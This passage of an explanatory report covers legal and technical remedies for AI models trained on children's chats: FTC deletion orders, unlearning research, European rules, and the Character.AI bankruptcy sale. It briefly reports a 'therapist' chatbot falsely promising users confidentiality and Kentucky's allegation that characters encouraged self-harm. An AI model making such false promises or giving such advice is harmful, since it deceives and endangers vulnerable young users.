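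The FTC used the same remedy in two other cases in May 2023. On 22 May it announced a settlement that required Edmodo, an education platform, to delete models built with children's data it had collected without permission from parents or schools. On 31 May, the day of the Alexa settlement, it announced that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, would have to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

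The government didn't publicly explain why Amazon could keep Alexa's models when Ring had to delete some of its own. One likely reason is that the companies broke the law at different stages. Kurbo and Edmodo allegedly never had valid permission to collect the data they trained on. Amazon did ask parents for consent, but the government objected to how long it kept the recordings and how it handled deletion. Many of its models probably learned from recordings while Amazon could still lawfully hold them. That wouldn't excuse models trained on transcripts that parents thought they had deleted, and the order could have treated those models separately.

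A chatbot company that knew a user was 11 and trained on her chats without a parent's consent would resemble Kurbo more than Amazon. If it had consent but kept her chats too long, it might keep its model, as Amazon did.

### Why a general model is harder to destroy

Everalbum's models recognised faces, and Kurbo's order concerned a weight-management app. A company can replace models like these fairly quickly. But a chatbot's model may have been trained on trillions of words, only a tiny share of them from minors' conversations, and millions of people may use it for work unrelated to children.

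The Everalbum and Kurbo orders covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Read literally, that wording would require a company to destroy a general model trained on even one child's worksheet. A judge would probably hesitate to order this. But if size alone protected a model, companies would have a reason to mix unlawful data into their largest models.

The influence of the data can also spread from one model to the next. If a company trained model A on children's chats and then trained model B on A's replies, destroying A would leave B unchanged. An order could cover B too, but it would need a limit, perhaps at models trained directly on A's output. If a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, no court can get every copy back.

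Investigations are slow, too. The FTC first demanded information from Amazon in July 2019, and the judge signed the order four years later. A chatbot company might release eight new models in that time. The company would then lose very little by destroying the one trained on the children's data, because it would have retired that model years earlier.

Deletion orders are still useful. A company that might lose a valuable model has a much stronger reason to check its training data than one that faces a fine equal to 35 minutes of revenue. But judges are unlikely to order the deletion of a large model, so the threat won't deter anyone for long. A court could choose a middle course, such as making the company retrain the model by a fixed date or give up the revenue it earns from the model in the meantime.

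### Retraining and training in parts

The most reliable way to remove data from a model is to retrain it without that data. For a large model, this can cost many millions of dollars and take months, so a company could afford to do it when a regulator orders it, but not every time a family changes its mind.

Retraining costs much less if the company adds conversations late in training. Developers usually train a model on general text first and then adjust it on conversations, saving copies of the model along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that the first stage costs $100 million and the second $5 million. If the minors' chats entered only in the second stage, the company can return to the copy it saved before that stage and repeat the stage without them for $5 million. It can do this if it kept that copy and knows which data went into each stage.

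In another approach, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, a company splits its training data in advance into, say, 20 parts and trains a separate model on each. It then combines the models' answers by vote. If a child withdraws her conversations, the company retrains only the model that used them, which is about a twentieth of the work. The saving disappears as requests accumulate. If 60 children scattered at random across the 20 parts withdraw, the company must retrain 19 of the 20 models on average. Each model also learns from less data, and running 20 large models to answer one question is expensive.

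FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, adapts the idea to language models. Each owner of a private dataset trains a module that plugs into a shared model, and anyone running the model can later remove that module without retraining the rest. A chatbot company could train one module on all the minors' conversations it uses. If a court found the training unlawful, the company could remove the module the same day. But if the rest of the model had learned from the module's output, some of the children's data would remain. To remove only one child's conversations, the company would still have to retrain the module.

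This seems the most practical safeguard for a company that insists on training on minors' conversations, because it makes a later ban easy to obey. It works only if the company sets it up before training.

### Making a model forget

Companies would prefer to edit a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, which researchers call unlearning. The target has a precise definition. Let D be the full training data, F the part the model should forget, and M the training method. An unlearning method U starts from the finished model M(D). It is exact if its results follow the same probabilities as those of M trained on D without F. A weaker version requires only that the two be close, for every set S of possible results:

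Pr[U(M(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. Together, these conditions are nearly the definition of differential privacy. A model trained with a strict user-level guarantee is close to the model that would have existed without any one child's data, so the company can honour a child's withdrawal without changing the model. But the guarantee weakens as more people withdraw, because the simple bound adds up each person's ε. Differential privacy could therefore help with a few withdrawals, but not with an order to remove every minor's data.

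For large language models, researchers mostly use methods with no such proof. A common one runs training in reverse on the text to forget, adjusting the weights to make each of its words less likely, while training normally on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. This takes far less computation than retraining, but it requires the text itself. A company asked to delete a child's chats would therefore have to use this method to remove them from its model before deleting them.

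### Whether the text comes back

Several teams have tested whether models retain text after unlearning it, and they often do. In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues made models unlearn news articles and Harry Potter books. When they used methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, an ordinary step that makes a model cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding cancelled most of the change.

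Also in 2025, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and fine-tuned it on general encyclopedia information about the series. It began producing passages from the books again. By analogy, a model that had unlearned a girl's messages about her brother might produce some of them again after further training on other children's messages about school fights.

Even full retraining can help expose the removed text if someone kept the old model. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker who can query the models from before and after retraining can compare them to see what changed, which in some tests doubled the success of attempts to extract the removed text. The retrained model kept none of that text, but the attacker could use its differences from the old model to guide the search. A company should therefore withdraw the old model when it releases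 the new one, which it can't do if people have downloaded the weights.

These tests probably exaggerate the risk to a typical child, because the first two used well-known books or news articles and the attackers had more access than ordinary chatbot users. A company that controls its model could reduce the risk further by blocking replies that contain the text. But a regulator who orders a company to remove children's data shouldn't accept that the data is gone just because the chatbot no longer repeats it when asked. The company should at least round the model's weights and fine-tune it on related text, then compare the results with those of a smaller model retrained without the data.

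### The European approach

In Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board considered what should happen to a model built with unlawfully processed data. It distinguished three situations.

If the model still contains personal data and the company that trained it also runs it, regulators must judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes running it unlawful too. If another company runs the model, that company should have appropriately checked whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. A school software company that rents a chatbot model could therefore be at fault if it never did so.

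The last situation is more favourable to developers. If a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later operation, as long as running it involves no personal data. The Board set a demanding test for anonymity. The chances of extracting personal data about people in the training set and of obtaining it through ordinary questions must both be insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Unlearned text comes back so often that a developer would struggle to pass that test by unlearning alone. Strict differential privacy would be better evidence, though it reduces the model's quality somewhat.

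Regulators can still punish the original training. The Board lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and deletion of the unlawfully used part of a dataset. Where partial deletion isn't possible, regulators may order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. A regulator would probably find it easier to justify deleting a small companion app's model than one that much of Europe's customer service relies on.

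The European test depends mostly on whether a model still exposes the people in its training data. The orders against Everalbum and Kurbo took away what the companies had gained, whether or not their models could reveal anyone. If a company trained on children's chats without permission but could prove that its model would never repeat any part of them, the European approach might let it keep using the model after paying a fine, while an order like Kurbo's would make it start again.

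## Whether privacy promises survive a sale: the Character.AI bankruptcy

The orders against Everalbum and Kurbo applied to the companies that had built the models. A company that runs out of money may sell its users' conversations, and the models it trained on them, to a buyer that never promised those users anything. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, is now selling its models and most of its users' chats. The case tests whether the limits a company accepts when it collects conversations also bind the next owner. As of 5 December 2026, a judge had not yet approved the sale.

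### From the chat ban to the auction

In October 2025, facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who had used its service, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Minors could still make stories and videos with the characters. Kentucky's attorney general says children got around the restriction by entering a false birth date. The company kept many of minors' earlier chats.

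On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections for children and other users in any sale. They were concerned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

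Character.AI then secured two opening bids, which set a minimum for the auction. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to its technology and other intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million for most of the rest, including the app, the models and users' chats. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and that its contract named no parent company or investors. Character.AI later identified the bidder's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

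At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect customers' privacy. Lucy Thomson took the role on 18 November. She and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog objected to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder but withdrew their objections once they knew who was behind the bidder, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. On 20 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected more broadly to the terms of the sale, which they said let the buyer do whatever it liked with the chats.

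Character.AI announced the results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay its $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence and some of Character.AI's legal claims. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI hopes to complete them around the end of the month.

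### Chats, profiles and risk scores

According to the attorneys general, the sale as planned in November included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The true number of minors is probably higher, since some will have given a false age. The chats came with users' profiles and IP addresses, which can reveal a rough location. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Other chats were sexually explicit, including some with children.

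The buyer would also have received risk scores that Character.AI had given to flagged users. Even if an independent board had limited how Character.AI used these scores, the board would have had no power over the buyer unless the sale terms or a law granted it.

Oregon's attorney general warns that the buyer could sell the chats again and wouldn't have to delete them when users asked (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

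### What users had been told

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Most people would probably think that selling an app and its users' chats for cash breaks that promise.

The company replied that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would keep the service running, and users' information had to move with it so that they could still reach their characters and old chats. That is a fair point, because many users would be upset to lose years of stories. But it doesn't justify letting the buyer use the chats for anything other than running the service.

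Character.AI also disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data it processes may contain personal information (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). This doesn't strictly contradict the promise not to sell, since training on a chat isn't selling it. But the company is now selling the models too, so a buyer will pay for whatever the models learned from users.

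The characters also promised privacy. When two consumer groups tested the service, a chatbot posing as a therapist told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A 13-year-old would be far more likely to remember this than anything in the privacy policy.

### What bankruptcy law requires

Congress wrote the main rule after a dispute over Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop. In 2000 Toysmart tried to sell its customer data, although its privacy policy had promised never to do so. The FTC sued, then settled and allowed a sale on certain conditions. In 2005 Congress restricted such sales in section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code and created the ombudsman's role.

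The restriction applies if a company's privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal information to unaffiliated buyers and is in effect on the day the company files for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information in only two situations:

- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- The court approves the sale after the appointment of an ombudsman. The judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would break another law.

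The second option lets a judge approve a sale that breaks the company's promise, after an independent review and a public hearing.

*In re 23andMe Holding Co*, a 2025 ruling by the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, suggests how a judge might apply the rule. 23andMe is a genetic testing company with about 13 million customers. The judge considered only the formal privacy policy in force on the filing date, not earlier versions or reassuring statements elsewhere on the company's website. By that reasoning, a judge wouldn't consider the therapist character's promise of secrecy either.

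23andMe had at times told customers that it didn't sell their personal information without explicit consent. But the same policy had always allowed the company to transfer that information as part of a sale of its assets, and the judge relied on that clause. The outcome for Character.AI may therefore depend largely on whether its policy contains a similar exception. If it does, the sale could comply with the policy even though few teenagers would have understood the policy that way.

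The ruling is more helpful to children on another point. 23andMe argued that a company whose policy permits a sale can ignore state laws that restrict such sales. The judge disagreed, noting that otherwise a bankrupt company could escape privacy laws by publishing a permissive enough policy. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says Character.AI's planned sale would break federal and California law. Proving this would give the states a much stronger case than relying on the company's promise alone. The Missouri ruling doesn't bind Judge Shannon, who sits in Delaware, but he may well find it persuasive.

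The Missouri judge approved the 23andMe sale partly because the buyer had accepted real obligations. Smirks and Pangs had accepted almost none in the contract it signed on 16 November. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes that contract in detail.

| | 23andMe | Character.AI, under the November contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A non-profit led by a co-founder | A new company backed by an investment firm |
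| Privacy policy after the sale | The same policy, with added protections | No commitment from the buyer |
| Requests to delete data | The buyer must go on honouring them | No duty to honour them, according to the states |
| Fresh consent from users | Not required | Not required |

In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman recommended asking every customer for consent before the transfer. The judge declined to require that consent, according to a summary in Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co*. Customers could still delete their accounts, and about 1.9 million did so during the bankruptcy. Character.AI's users can also delete their accounts, but a 15-year-old who lost access to open-ended chat a year ago may have forgotten she has one.

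The November contract also required a court order protecting Smirks and Pangs from liability for users' earlier interactions with the service. The order couldn't impose duties that the buyer hadn't accepted. Character.AI made some assurances about privacy and minors in the contract, but only to the buyer, and they expired when the sale closed.

These terms may have changed at the auction. Character.AI now says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. Users could rely on this commitment much more if Judge Shannon wrote it into his order, because a new owner can rewrite an ordinary privacy policy.

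### The models in the sale

Jones reports that the states asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them. They cited the Kurbo and Everalbum orders as precedents.

Kentucky had already sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026, accusing the company of training on minors' chats. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first of its kind by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) alleges that characters designed to imitate friendship led children, including some under 13, to disclose their names, feelings and health problems. It also alleges that the company used these disclosures to improve its language model and earn subscription revenue, without verifiable parental consent and without telling users.

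No court has ruled on these allegations. The company's disclosure supports the general claim that it trained on users' chats. Whether it concealed this depends on when it published the disclosure and how clearly it informed users. The partly redacted public version of Kentucky's complaint gives little detail about how the training worked.

Four days before the bankruptcy, Reuters reported that Kentucky had further alleged that characters sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). If the allegation is true and the company trained on whole conversations without removing these replies, the buyer could get a model that has learned to repeat them.

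The timing of the sale matters because the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Kentucky wants financial penalties, an end to the alleged practices and the surrender of the company's gains, but its complaint doesn't specifically ask the court to destroy any models. If Kentucky won in 2028 and then asked for a deletion order like Kurbo's, Character.AI would no longer own the models, and Smirks and Pangs would argue that it had bought them free of that claim. Disney's licence could further complicate deletion if it includes copies of the same models.

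However, the states are asking for a lot. The Kurbo and Everalbum orders came from settlements with the companies accused of wrongdoing, while Judge Shannon would have to take the models from creditors before any court had ruled the training unlawful. The app also needs a model to run. Smirks and Pangs could switch to another one but would probably offer less, and the characters might behave differently.

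According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. An expert could use these records to find out which models were trained on minors' chats. Jones wants the judge to pause the sale while someone checks. A pause could be expensive, since 23andMe estimated that a delay of several months would cost it at least $20 million. The judge could instead approve the sale on condition that, by a fixed date, the buyer replaces any model trained on minors' chats. The buyer would know about this cost before paying, and the service could stay open in the meantime.

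### Leaving out the minors' accounts

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that no accounts of under-18 users, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. A week earlier, the attorneys general had been fighting a plan that included those accounts and that data. The winning bid was still more than three times the opening offer, so the buyer evidently found the deal worthwhile without the minors' chats.

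The exclusion probably won't cover every conversation with a minor. It will miss minors who registered as adults, unless Character.AI has worked out their real ages. The announcement also refers to "under-18 users", which seems to mean people who are under 18 now. The service opened to the public in September 2022, so someone who confided in a character at 15 could be 19 today, and her old chats might move with her account. Character.AI asks for birth dates, so it could largely fix this second problem by removing everything users wrote before they turned 18.

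The announcement lists the AI models among the assets that Smirks and Pangs will receive, and the exclusion covers only accounts and their data. Unless the final terms exclude more, the buyer will get any model trained on minors' chats.

The company also didn't explain in the announcement what will happen to the chats it keeps. It may need some of them as evidence in lawsuits. But a bankrupt company that has sold its product and will soon have few staff is poorly placed to protect the private chats of two million minors. Judge Shannon could order it to delete whatever it has no legal duty to keep, and appoint someone to hold the rest securely.

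### Who else can get stored chats

Character.AI could have avoided much of this dispute by deleting minors' old chats when it ended open-ended chat for them in 2025. It was already facing lawsuits and would have had to preserve any relevant records, but it could have barred its product and training teams from accessing them.

Companies have a reason to keep old conversations because they can reuse them to train each new model. But keeping them also makes them available to people a child's family never had in mind, such as a future owner. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer. A parent who had carefully judged whether to trust Character.AI would therefore have learned nothing about who might hold the chats next.

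Hackers are another risk. In 2023, they stole the personal data of about 7 million 23andMe customers. The legal claims that followed were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances, and the affected customers became its main creditors. 23andMe then sold its business, including customers' genetic data, partly to pay those customers. Most of them were presumably adults, but children's technology companies are vulnerable too, as the VTech break-in showed.

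Lawyers and investigators can also get stored chats. Kentucky's public complaint reproduces messages from two teenagers who died by suicide. Their families had chosen to make those messages public in their own lawsuits. But a court can order a company to hand over the chats of people who have nothing to do with a case, usually with some restrictions on who may read them.

A company could promise to delete minors' chats if it went bankrupt, but that promise would be hard to keep. By then the chats would be assets that creditors could want sold, and the company would need the court's permission to destroy them. Routine deletion, perhaps after 30 or 90 days, is much safer because the company still controls the data. The company would have to train on the chats within that period or not at all, and a buyer could still acquire any model already trained on them.
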